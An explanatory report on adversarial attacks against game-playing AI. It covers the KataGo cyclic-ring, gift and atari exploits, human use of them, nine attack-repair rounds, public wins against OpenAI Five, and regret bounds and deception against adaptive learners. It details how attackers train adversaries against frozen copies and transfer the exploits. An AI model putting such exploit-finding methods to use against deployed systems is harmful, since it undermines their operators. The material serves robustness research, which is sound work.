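### Using the exploit without a computer

Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who won 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo bot, was on the research team. He learned the attack from records of the adversary's games and then played without help from a program. The bot ran a customised version of KataGo on a public Go server, and its operator had no connection with the researchers. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to any human or machine. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

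Pelrine had learned a general plan rather than a fixed series of moves. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes it. The player makes a small group with barely enough room to survive, lets the program surround it, loosely surrounds the program's stones in turn, and starts taking away their liberties. The player carries on even if a count of liberties suggests that the race is lost, because the program will often play elsewhere instead of defending the surrounding stones. The plan leaves room to respond to whatever the opponent does, so small changes in the program's play would not spoil it. But it requires skill. The explainer says most readers probably couldn't pull it off, and compares Pelrine's level to that of an international master in chess.

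The adversary therefore needed a frozen copy of the program to learn the attack, but Pelrine did not need one to use it. This matters for any company that keeps its system's weights secret. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could develop an attack on an open-source system and use it against a closed one with the same weakness.

### Programs with different weights

KataGo's history shows that a program can keep changing without losing a weakness. The final adversary beat the latest network and also did well against a snapshot from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. The developers trained the program for years between the two, but none of that training dealt with the weakness. They began training it on ring positions in December 2022, after the attack became known. The adversary had practised against the older snapshot earlier in its own training, which makes its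 success there less surprising, but both networks must have had the weakness.

The final adversary did poorly against a much earlier and weaker snapshot of the network, though the snapshot may not have recognized the threat. The team's Go expert looked at the snapshot's games against an earlier form of the attack and noticed that it often made unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of them happened to save its stones.

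Other exploits are much more closely tied to one version of a program. The attack that made KataGo pass too early won 99.9% of games against the latest network without search, but as the adversary using it became more specialised, its win rate against the quarter-way snapshot fell to about 22%. Training that adversary took only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, but a routine update might well have stopped it. How much a system is protected by changing therefore depends on the weakness.

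Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are a harder test of the cyclic attack because other teams had trained them separately. Wang and colleagues played their adversary against both without further training, and it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are high for an adversary that a novice can beat, since even the best humans almost never beat programs playing at this level. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the researchers calculate that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the top 250.

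The adversary was also handicapped in these games because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent, so it repeatedly predicted moves that the other programs didn't make. Pelrine could adjust to the actual position, and he beat Leela Zero with the same basic plan. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with rings, and all three badly misjudged them. The differences in win rate probably depend more on how well the attacker can steer each program into the trap than on whether the program can recognize it.

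All these programs used convolutional networks, so if Wu's explanation was right, a different design might help. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this by training a Go program built on a vision transformer. A single transformer layer can combine information from any parts of the board, so the network does not have to relay liberty counts from neighbour to neighbour. The program reached roughly the level of the strongest professionals and won two of three games against professional players.

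The vision transformer had the same weakness. *Vision transformer*, a page of game records published with that research, reports that the original adversary, without further training, beat it in 2.5% of games. After the researchers retrained the adversary against the transformer, it won 78%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the transformer used 512 visits per move in the first test and 65,536 in the second. But more search normally makes a program harder to beat, so the comparison probably understates how much the retraining helped. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a cyclic attack.

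The result rules out convolution as the root cause, though the transformer may have learned a different but equally flawed shortcut. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that trains only against copies of itself has little incentive to explore strange positions, and if both copies misjudge rings, playing each other won't correct the error.

Replacing a system with a newly trained one can apparently bring back a weakness that developers had already fixed. In one of the professional games, Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, beat the transformer after it went wrong in a complicated opening pattern called the flying dagger. Earlier Go programs were known to have trouble with this pattern, and KataGo's developers had dealt with it by adding hand-made training positions. The transformer's training didn't include those positions, and the weakness returned. Li agreed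 to avoid the pattern in a second game and lost.

Knowing the type of weakness was therefore enough for an opponent to win sometimes, but winning most of the time took either a skilled human or more training against the particular target. Frequent changes to a program could make that extra training harder, but they would do less against someone who already understands the attack.

### Why more search did not remove the weakness

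With unlimited search, a program would never make a mistake. The passing attack stopped working once KataGo used a modest search of 32 visits per move. But the cyclic attack won 72% of games against a victim that examined more than 16,000 times as many positions per move as the adversary.

The search is supposed to correct the network's errors, but it relies on the network to evaluate the positions where it stops. If the network rates the ring as safe in all those positions, searching more of them gives the same wrong answer. The search detects the danger only if it follows a line of play far enough to reach the ring's capture.

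Wang and colleagues measured this distance in games the adversary had won by counting the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture. If the distance is eight moves and each player has 100 possible moves at every turn, there are 10^16 sequences, and a billion visits would cover only one in ten million. KataGo concentrates its visits on the moves its network rates as promising rather than spreading them evenly. This normally makes the search far more efficient, but here it directs the search away from the line that would reveal the mistake.

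More search helped in many positions, but not in all. The researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and returned to the last position in each that it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But those games came from an earlier adversary that had practised only against victims using up to 256 visits. In five positions taken from games KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move every time when given a billion.

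The adversary had apparently learned to set up captures that the victim had to prevent further in advance. In 25 wins against the victim with less search, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to prevent it, compared with 8.4 moves in 25 wins by the fully trained adversary against KataGo with ten million visits. A gap of that size would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time.

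The history of the adversary's training fits this explanation. For most of its 545 million training steps, it struggled against opponents that searched. It began to beat opponents using 4,096 visits consistently only near the end, when it was setting traps that took longer to close. Search worked as a defence until the adversary had practised enough against it. The attackers could run the same search on their own machines as often as they liked.

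### Repeated wins against OpenAI Five

The Go attack doesn't show whether people can find a repeatable exploit by playing against a system they can't copy. OpenAI's experiment with the video game Dota 2 offers some evidence. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters fight over a map, and a team wins by destroying a structure in the other's base. OpenAI Five, which controlled its five characters with copies of one neural network, beat the reigning world champions on April 13, 2019. The following week, the company let the public play against it for a little over three days. OpenAI (2019) said it wanted to learn how exploitable the system was, and noted that its earlier one-on-one bot had been vulnerable to clever strategies.

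*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, which won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. The win rate slightly overstates OpenAI Five's strength, because human players abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as their losses, sometimes before the main part of the game had begun. Human teams won about 1% of the games they finished.

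Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team beat the bot ten times and that three other teams each beat it three times in a row. According to ONE Esports, a gaming news site, the first team's ten wins were consecutive, and it used split-pushing each time, which means attacking several parts of the map at once and avoiding head-on fights. A team with an even chance in each game has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning ten in a row, so this team had probably found something that worked most of the time.

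These figures are slightly inconsistent. If one team won ten games and three others won at least three each, at most 23 wins remain for the other 25 winning teams, each of which must have won at least one. The news reports and the paper may have counted teams differently. The discrepancy casts little doubt on the long streak, but the exact number of teams with repeated wins is uncertain.

OpenAI Five may also have changed during the public games. Engadget describes it as the bot that had beaten the champions, but Berner and colleagues date the end of its training run to April 22, the day after the games finished, so OpenAI could have switched to slightly newer weights partway through. The training they describe, however, used games between the current network and itself or its older versions. The winning team therefore faced something close to a fixed target, because even a newer network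 would have had only a few more days of self-play and would not have learned from the games it had just lost to people.

This case complements the Go results because, as far as the reports show, the winning team had no private copy of OpenAI Five and no program searching for its weaknesses. Within a few days, the team found a strategy it could repeat, while thousands of other teams did not. But Dota players already knew about split-pushing, so the team may have needed to discover only that OpenAI Five handled it badly. The results also do not show how long the strategy would have kept working if OpenAI had trained the network against it.

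During the event, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, responded to people who said the losses showed that the system couldn't adapt. In a post quoted by the technology site Packt Hub, he recalled that critics had blamed earlier defeats on a lack of strategy, which longer training had overcome, and suggested that it might work again. It might have, since a network that has seen more strategies needs to adapt less often. But the Go programs had also trained on enormous numbers of self-play games and still had a blind spot.

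### Memory without new weights

OpenAI Five had one way to adapt with its weights frozen. Its network was recurrent, so it carried an internal memory from moment to moment. Berner and colleagues describe its choices as depending on its past observations, not just on the current state of the game. If its opponents split up early, that could affect how it played twenty minutes later.

What the network picked up in this way was not enough to stop the team that won ten in a row. It had learned through self-play what to remember and how to respond, so its memory would be most useful against strategies that resembled those in its training. It also presumably began each game with a blank memory, so nothing it picked up in one loss could help it in the next.

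A language-model agent with frozen weights could keep a written record of earlier rounds and read it before the next one. It would then not have to start from scratch each round, provided that it could identify why it had lost and work out a better response. Having the record doesn't guarantee that it can do either. KataGo, for example, had every stone of the ring in its input and still misjudged the ring.

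Even if an agent has a memory, an attacker who can copy it together with its notes can try an attack, restore the copy to its earlier state and try another, so the agent remains a fixed target for private practice. An attacker who can reach the agent only through its live service, and cannot erase its notes, leaves a record of each attempt while searching for weaknesses.

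## Whether a repair stops the next version of the attack

A defender who has records of an attack can train the system on them. KataGo's developers have done this with the cyclic attack since December 2022, and researchers have attacked the repaired program several times since. Their results depend heavily on how much KataGo searches, measured in visits per move, so a win rate means little without that number. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's December 2023 network needed only 64 visits per move to play better than any human.

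### KataGo's repairs from 2022 to 2024

The first repair was to start some self-play games from hand-written positions with a ring already in danger, so that the network learned from whether the ring lived or died. At first, about 0.08% of self-play games started this way. Online players then found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and the developers added those too, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent.

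The repair worked against the attack that prompted it, as the original adversary never beat the December 2023 network. But that adversary's win rate fell sharply only after KataGo had trained for several hundred million steps, which took at least a couple of months at its pace then.

In 2023 the team that built the original attack trained their adversary further against a network that had practised on rings for five months. The retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained two more adversaries against the December 2023 network.

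One of them found a weakness unrelated to rings. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a position where it could normally capture one in return. Go's superko rule forbids recreating an earlier board position, and the adversary sets up the game so that the recapture would break this rule. A group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost then survives. The gift adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, so it had the information it needed to avoid the trap.

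The gift attack could have been a side effect of the ring training, since the adversary did poorly against older networks. David Wu thinks the adversary was just highly specialised to the December 2023 network. When he tested the older networks on positions from the attack, they misjudged those positions too.

While training the other adversary, the researchers kept replacing its opponent with KataGo's latest network from August to December 2023, as KataGo went on practising against rings. The adversary still learned a cyclic attack that won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. However, KataGo was not learning from its losses to this adversary, so its changes were not responses to the new attack. The adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that the earlier repair may have narrowed its options.

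In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary had gone from winning 91% of games to winning none of 200 at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. This repair also took effect faster than the first one.

Tseng and colleagues then took the retrained adversary from 2023 and trained it against the May 2024 network. The adversary learned to make KataGo build a longer, larger ring, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They stopped while it was still improving, because training against an opponent that searches so much had come to require a lot of compute.

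| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (no ring training) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, moving target | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, moving target | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, moving target | 4,096 | 3% |
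| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The weakness to larger rings predates the February repair. The newest adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, a higher rate than the adversary trained for that network, which had learned to exploit a different weakness. A human expert used the larger-ring attack successfully against the December network too.

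All this training helped KataGo somewhat. The June 2022 network, which didn't have it, lost 72% of games to the original adversary even at ten million visits. But each repair stopped the known attack while another version of it still worked.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu was repairing a program meant mainly to play ordinary Go well, so he used attack positions sparingly. Tseng and colleagues tested what would happen if a developer made resistance to attack the priority and kept repairing. They started with the June 2022 network as the victim and the original cyclic adversary as the attacker, and ran nine rounds.

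Each round began with the repair. The victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength. In preliminary tests, a larger share of games against the adversary often made the victim much weaker at ordinary Go, while a much smaller share slowed the repair. The researchers stopped training the victim when its win rate against the adversary levelled off.

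They then froze the victim and trained the adversary against it. The adversary usually started against a victim with very little search, and the victim's visits doubled each time the adversary won often enough. This phase ended when the adversary won most games at a target number of visits, or when the researchers decided it had used enough computing power. The victim then faced the new adversary in the next round.

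The table shows how many days each phase would take on one V100 processor, and the group of stones each new adversary built inside the ring.

| Round | Repair (V100 days) | New attack (V100 days) | Most victim visits reached in attack training | Group inside the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 | Small and secure |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 | Very large |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 | Not described |
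| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 | Small, at the edge of the adversary's own territory |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 | As in round 4 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 | As in round 4 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 | Usually two or three repeating capture fights |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 | Usually one repeating capture fight |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 | Small diamond |

Every repair worked against the attack it targeted. At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on. It also resisted the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because their games were still in its training data, though the researchers had not planned to keep them there.

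Even in these successes, the victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, although the adversary played badly apart from its one trick. They still lost often when they searched very little. In the last round, the victim's win rate in training games stayed at about 97% with 300 visits, while its win rate with 8 visits rose from 49% to 74%. Much of the defence therefore came from search catching mistakes that the network still made.

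The final adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against a victim using more than 512. The experiment ended before the victim could train against this adversary. Judging by the first nine repairs, a tenth would probably have stopped the attack. The 42% win rate therefore shows that new attacks could still be found after nine rounds, not that the victim couldn't learn to handle this one.

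The repairs did seem to increase the compute needed to train new attacks. The first-round adversary needed 238 V100 days to reach a victim using 1,024 visits, while the ninth-round adversary needed 1,005 to reach one using 512. The comparison is rough because the researchers changed several training settings along the way. The adversaries of rounds 5, 6 and 8 made little progress against victims using 16 visits or more. But those victims were probably no safer than the final one, since the ninth adversary beat all of them, even when they used a lot of search.

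### Attackers from outside the experiment

A real attacker would not normally have copies of all nine victims to practise on, so Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary against only the final one. They started it from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, so that it would be free to find a different kind of attack, but it found another cyclic attack.

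A Go stone is in atari when the opponent can capture it on the next move. This adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari and gets the victim to build a ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a gap between them. It is normally safe because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can play at the other. The adversary waits until the ring is nearly surrounded and then threatens to split a joint. The victim makes the usual reply, which fills the ring's last liberty, and loses the whole ring on the next move. It could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari.

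The atari attack won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A second outside adversary, which started from the finished cyclic attack and opened each game by passing a few times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. These adversaries did not win just by searching more than the victim. Even with no search, the atari adversary won 13% of games against a victim using 512 visits.

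The nine repairs gave real protection against outside attackers, as long as the victim searched enough. It is unclear how long that protection would last. The atari adversary had stopped improving, but the original cyclic adversary had also struggled for a long time before its breakthrough. The ninth adversary's wins at 65,536 visits show that exploitable weaknesses remained.

The protection came with a small loss of ordinary playing strength. When both used 4,096 visits, the June 2022 network won 66% of games against the final victim, which had been trained from it. The final victim was still far stronger than any human, and simplified training settings may account for some of the loss.

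### What repairs and attacks cost

Over the nine rounds, repairs took 282 V100 days and attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much, which seems to favour the defender. But training the atari adversary took 1,401 V100 days, less than 5% of the 28,296 that went into the final victim, which seems to favour the attacker.

The 18-to-1 ratio is the compute used to fix an attack relative to the compute used to find it. The 5% is the compute used to find an attack as a share of all the compute used on the victim, including 21,681 V100 days of ordinary training before the first round.

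The victim's total also includes the compute used to train its practice adversaries, because it could not have practised without them. From the original attack through the last repair, the defence added about 6,600 V100 days to the total. Only 4% of that went into changing the victim, and the rest went into finding attacks. A defender who wants to repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them also has to do most of the attacker's work.

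KataGo's developers avoided most of this computation in February 2024 because the researchers gave them the results of two attacks that had taken roughly 2,800 V100 days of new training to find. The repair took much less. KataGo's entire training from December 2022 to May 2024 took about 18,400 V100 days. If a few tenths of a percent of that went to games that started from attack positions, the repair took around 50 V100 days. A malicious attacker would not share the results, so the defender would learn about the attack only from its losses.

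Attackers can also reuse earlier work. The larger-ring attack of 2024 took 293 more V100 days, under 1% of the compute used to train KataGo by then, because it started from an existing adversary. Counting that adversary's training brings the figure to 9%.

The ratio of 18 to 1 is only rough. The researchers stopped training some adversaries before they were effective, and they suspect about 420 V100 days in round 4 were unnecessary. Without those days the ratio would be about 17 to 1, so the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

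Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage because they need only one attack that works. But since defending against a known attack takes so few resources, they also think that training a Go program on a large enough collection of attacks may fully defend it. Finding attacks is the bottleneck, so they recommend looking for faster ways to generate a wide variety. Whether this would succeed depends on how many variations of an attack each repair stops.

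### Why Libratus's repairs covered more

Libratus's overnight repairs applied to more than the professionals' own style of play, because the program looked for equilibrium play after each new bet. A new opponent who made the same bet the next morning would have faced the same defence, even if they otherwise played differently from the professionals.

A repair also helped against similar bets. In the earlier example of a bluff into a pot of 200 chips, an opponent who bets b chips when Libratus responds as if to a bet of s earns on average

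200 × (s − b) / (200 + s)

chips. If Libratus adds a bet of 110 to its list and treats a bluff of 100 as that instead of as 150, the profit falls from about 28.6 chips to 6.5, and with 105 it falls to 3.3. A limited number of repairs can therefore cover the whole range of bets reasonably well.

Go positions do not vary along a scale like this. One extra stone can take away a ring's last liberty, so two positions that look almost identical may need opposite responses.

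Training on examples adjusts the network's weights until it handles those examples well. The network might learn to count the liberties of any ring correctly, in which case a single repair would cover every cyclic attack. Or it might learn to be careful when it sees a certain kind of group inside the ring, and an adversary could then get around the repair by changing the group. The nine rounds look much more like the second case. The researchers say that the differences between the attacks hardly matter to a human defender, and that someone who can beat one could almost certainly beat them all.

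The choice of opponent also mattered. In the nine rounds, the victim practised against a frozen adversary that repeated the same trick, so it could improve its results by learning to beat it.

The hand-written patch against the earlier passing attack is closer to a Libratus repair, because it prevents a clearly defined kind of mistake. The researchers left this type of patch on when they trained adversaries against victims that searched very little, so that the adversaries could not use the passing attack. People can also counter a cyclic attack with a simple rule, which is to capture the small group inside the ring before the ring falls. An amateur can follow it almost every time. Writing this rule into a program would probably be harder than stopping the program from passing, because the program would have to recognise the danger early enough and decide when the capture is worth a move.

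### What counts as a new attack

Whether these repairs succeeded depends partly on whether similar attacks count as the same attack. In the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language summary of the research, one commenter asked whether the attacks were fundamentally the same or exposed different problems. Wu replied that the atari attack and the attack on the vision-transformer program were both still cyclic attacks.

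Wu also explained why there could be so many versions. The ring may contain a large eye (an enclosed empty space that helps a group survive), a small one or none. Its stones may be solidly or loosely connected. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may be racing to capture an outside group, trying to make eyes, or both. There may or may not be a repeating capture fight. These features allow 108 combinations, before counting the size of the ring or the liberties of each group. Once an adversary finds a version that works, it has little reason to look for others, so its choice is somewhat arbitrary.

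This makes it risky to judge a repair by retesting it against the same adversary, because defeating that adversary shows only that one version of the attack no longer works. Training on some kinds of ring and testing on others would be more informative, as would training a new adversary from a different starting point, which the researchers did with the atari attack.

KataGo's developers and the researchers repaired about a dozen weaknesses, if each version of the attack counts separately, but they never fully repaired the misjudgment of rings behind them. Counting each version is useful to someone who expects to face the same adversary again. Treating the misjudgment as a single weakness is better for predicting what a new attacker will find.

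Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if an ordinarily skilled person, without hindsight, could never take over some of its decisions and reliably get a much better result. This standard doesn't depend on counting attacks, and none of the repaired programs met it. In the gift attack, for example, a person would keep the two stones. By this standard, the gift attack was also worse news than another ring would have been, because it exploited a different kind of mistake, one that practice on rings had done nothing to prevent.

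### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The strongest published attacks on KataGo were tested on versions more than two years behind the current one. In May 2024, KataGo's developers began releasing larger, stronger networks. Tseng and colleagues tested the last network of the older design because the larger ones would have required changes to their software. Development has continued since then, and in the release notes for version 1.16.5 the developers still ask volunteers to donate computing time for training.

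KataGo also adopted transformers in 2026. According to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, the new networks give much stronger analysis at about the same speed, with "fewer misreads in complicated fights". That could include fights over rings, but the announcement gives no results from cyclic attacks. The researchers' own transformer was vulnerable, so the new design alone doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. But their transformer had never trained on attack positions, which KataGo's developers have been collecting for years. The new networks may well resist the published attacks, but it is still unknown whether they would resist a newly trained adversary.

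KataGo lost a prominent match in July 2026, but apparently not because of this weakness. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, started each game with two extra stones and won two of the three. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says it reportedly searched 26,000 variations in that time.

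Accounts of the games describe ordinary Go. Shin lost the first after a mistake in a corner, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. In the second, he cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two and protected his lead through a long fight. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) says that in the third he concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting. None of these reports mentions a captured ring.

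The second game did involve an older repair. It began with the flying dagger, the opening pattern that had caught out the researchers' transformer. KataGo starts 14% of its self-play games from specially chosen positions that rarely come up otherwise, partly to improve its handling of this pattern. Yangcheng Evening News reports that Shin chose the opening to reduce the space in which KataGo could catch up. He played more than 50 moves of it without a mistake, and neither newspaper's account mentions a mistake by KataGo there. The repair seems to have held, though one game is not much of a test. A single opening pattern, even a complicated one, is also a narrower target for repair than every ring that might form on the board.

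Shin said afterwards that he still was not confident he could beat KataGo consistently with two extra stones. Pelrine had used the cyclic attack to beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine extra stones, but Shin's result does not show whether that attack would still work on the current program.

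## What adaptation guarantees and how opponents can misuse it

None of KataGo's repairs came with a proof about what the next attacker could achieve, but such a proof exists for simpler contests. A player who faces the same choice repeatedly can adapt using a method called Hedge, or multiplicative weights, which limits how much any opponent wins per round in the long run, even an opponent who knows exactly how the player adapts. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) applies the method to repeated games.

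### How Hedge works

Libratus kept running totals of regret while practising against itself. A Hedge player keeps similar totals during the contest. Suppose it can choose from N strategies in each of T rounds, and each strategy earns between 0 and 1 point per round. The player's regret is the total that the best single strategy would have earned in hindsight, minus the player's own total. Hedge keeps regret small with four steps:

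1. Give every strategy a weight of 1.
2. Pick a strategy at random, with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, work out what every strategy would have earned against the opponent's move.
4. Multiply each weight by e^(η × that strategy's earnings), and go back to step 2. The number η is the learning rate, which sets how much a single round counts.

In Ann's game of rock-paper-scissors, a win scores one point, a tie half a point and a loss zero. Suppose her opponent keeps throwing paper, and η is set so that a full point multiplies a weight by four. After one round, the weights for rock, paper and scissors are 1, 2 and 4, so Ann throws scissors 57% of the time. After two rounds, the weights are 1, 4 and 16, and she throws scissors 76% of the time. After three rounds, she throws scissors 88% of the time.

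That is a hasty learner. The standard choice, which *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024) also gives, is η = √(8 ln N / T), where ln is the natural logarithm. For three strategies and 100 rounds, η is about 0.3, and a full point multiplies a weight by only 1.35. With this rate, the player's total regret is at most √(T ln N / 2), averaged over its random choices. Dividing by T gives the regret per round:

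average regret ≤ √(ln N / 2T)

With 1,000 strategies, this comes to about 0.19 after 100 rounds and 0.019 after 10,000. The bound grows slowly as strategies are added, reaching only 0.026 after 10,000 rounds with a million of them. Freund and Schapire's own version is about twice as large but shrinks at the same rate.

The proof follows the sum of all the weights. At the end, this sum is at least as large as the weight of the best strategy, which is e^(η × its total earnings). The sum started at N. In each round, it grew by a factor of at most e^(η × the player's expected earnings + η²/8), because the player mostly picks the strategies with large weights. Combining the two facts gives

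total regret ≤ ln N / η + ηT / 8

The first term is the loss from not knowing at the start which strategy is best, and the second is the loss from overreacting to single rounds. Faster learning reduces the first term but increases the second, and the standard learning rate makes them equal.

### Why an opponent cannot keep winning

In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy earns at least the game's value, v, per round on average, whatever the opponent does. An equilibrium strategy may be a mixture, but a mixture earns the average of what its parts earn, so the best single strategy in hindsight does at least as well. Hedge comes close to that strategy. A Hedge player therefore averages at least

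v − √(ln N / 2T)

per round. It doesn't need to compute an equilibrium or even know the value of the game. Freund and Schapire also let the opponent see the player's probabilities before each move. Only the random pick itself has to stay secret.

Ann's fixed preference for rock loses her an average of 1/4 point per round against an opponent who knows about it, or 250 points over 1,000 rounds and 2,500 over 10,000. If she used Hedge instead, she would expect to lose at most 47 points over 1,000 rounds and 148 over 10,000. The opponent's winnings could keep growing, but more and more slowly. Hedge would also let Ann exploit an opponent's habits. Against constant paper, she would eventually win nearly every round, whereas throwing the three signs evenly would gain her nothing on average.

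Even an opponent who knows that a player uses Hedge cannot get around the limit. *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023) examines this case in games with two options on each side. The opponent's best plan is a specific sequence of moves that it can work out before the first round, and the limit still applies to that sequence. In *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*, Freund and Schapire prove that a variant of their method is optimal in a strong sense, which leaves little room for a better learning rule.

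### What the proof assumes

Hedge does nearly as well as the best strategy on the player's list, so the list needs to contain a good one. If a player used Hedge to choose among 1,000 KataGo networks from before December 2022, all of which misjudge rings, it would settle on whichever network lost least often to the cyclic attack. If that network lost 90% of its games, the player would lose about 90% too.

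In a complicated game, a list long enough to contain a good reply would be enormous. A player with D separate yes-or-no decisions to plan for has 2^D complete plans, so ln N is about 0.69 × D. The simplified poker game that Libratus solved had about 10^12 decision points. By this formula, bringing the average regret down to even a tenth of the largest possible payoff would take tens of trillions of hands, while the match in Pittsburgh lasted 120,000.

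The third step of Hedge is also difficult because the player must find out what its alternatives would have earned. Ann can work this out from her opponent's throw, but a poker player who folds usually doesn't see the opponent's cards and can't tell whether calling would have won. In *Gambling in a rigged casino*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues model this harder problem as a gambler at a row of slot machines who sees only the payout of the machine he plays. With 1,000 machines, he needs 1,000 rounds just to try each one once. Even when the machines have fixed odds, total regret under the method that Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) use in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* grows with √(NT) instead of √(T ln N). Ignoring constants, a player with 1,000 options would then need about 145 times as many rounds to reach the same average regret.

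Even with full information, a player choosing among 1,000 strategies needs about 34,500 rounds to bring average regret down to 0.01. At ten games of Go a day, that is more than nine years. For three rounds or fewer, the formula gives a number above 1, which guarantees nothing because average regret can't exceed 1.

The bound also applies only to totals, so it helps little where one loss can end the contest. Suppose each round is an attempted break-in, and a defender scores 1 if the system holds and 0 if it doesn't. With 1,000 defences to choose from and 10,000 attempts, the bound allows up to about 186 more break-ins than the best single defence would have suffered. A shop dealing with card fraud might accept that, but the operator of a power station could not.

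### Teaching a player the wrong lesson

If a player's next move depends on its opponent's past moves, the opponent can choose moves to influence what the player does next. Sandholm calls this the "get taught and exploited" problem.

Suppose Ann goes back to keeping a tally and countering her opponent's most common sign. The opponent proposes 20 rounds for one point each and a final round for 100 points, then throws paper in the first 20. Ann starts throwing scissors after the first round and wins the next 19. In the final round she throws scissors again, the opponent throws rock, and she finishes about 81 points behind. If she had ignored the opponent and chosen each sign at random with equal probability, she would have expected to break even. Ahmadi and colleagues compare this kind of play to that of a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money.

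Hedge can protect Ann here, but only if she knows how high the stakes might go. Suppose she rescales her payoffs so that losing 100 points counts as 0 and winning 100 counts as 1. A one-point round then hardly changes her weights. After the opponent has played paper 20 times, she throws scissors 35.5% of the time, paper 33.3% and rock 31.2%, so she loses only about two points on average to the opponent's rock. But she also wins less than half a point from the first 20 rounds, compared with the 19 she won using the tally. If she had set up Hedge for one-point rounds, not expecting the higher stakes in the last one, she would have won about 16 points and then lost nearly 100.

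An opponent can sometimes mislead an adaptive learner without losing any points. In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' examples, a deceiver picks heads or tails and a learner tries to guess which. A right guess wins the learner a point from the deceiver, and a wrong guess loses one. The learner can also sit out a round for a tiny payment. It always takes the option that would have earned the most so far, a rule known as follow-the-leader. The deceiver alternates tails and heads. When one side has come up more often, the learner guesses that side and is wrong. When both have come up equally often, sitting out would have earned slightly more, so the learner sits out. After 100 rounds, the deceiver has won 51 points and lost none.

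The deceiver would have gained nothing against a fair coin, and a learner using Hedge would have had an expected loss of at most 15 points. Follow-the-leader does so badly because it never randomises, so anyone who knows the record can predict its next move.

Ahmadi and colleagues measured how much a player usually gains by deceiving follow-the-leader, using games with random payoffs, 500 for each setting. They compared the payoff from the best deceptive play with the most a player could get by announcing a fixed mixture of moves and sticking to it. The extra payoff from deception was consistently small in games where the players' interests could overlap. In zero-sum games it was much larger, and it increased with the number of moves available. It also rose roughly in line with the number of rounds, so this learner did not become harder to fool as the contest went on. The games were small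 and the learner was naive, so the results are little guide to how often deception would work on a more careful learner.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that no efficient method can come close to the best deception in every large game, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. This gives a learner only limited protection, because an attacker needs only a deception that improves its own result, and in small games even the best one is easy to compute. Hiding the learning rule may not help much either. An attacker can learn to earn about half of the maximum if it knows a list of rules the learner might be using, the learner remembers only a fixed number of moves, and the attacker can clear that memory with harmless moves.

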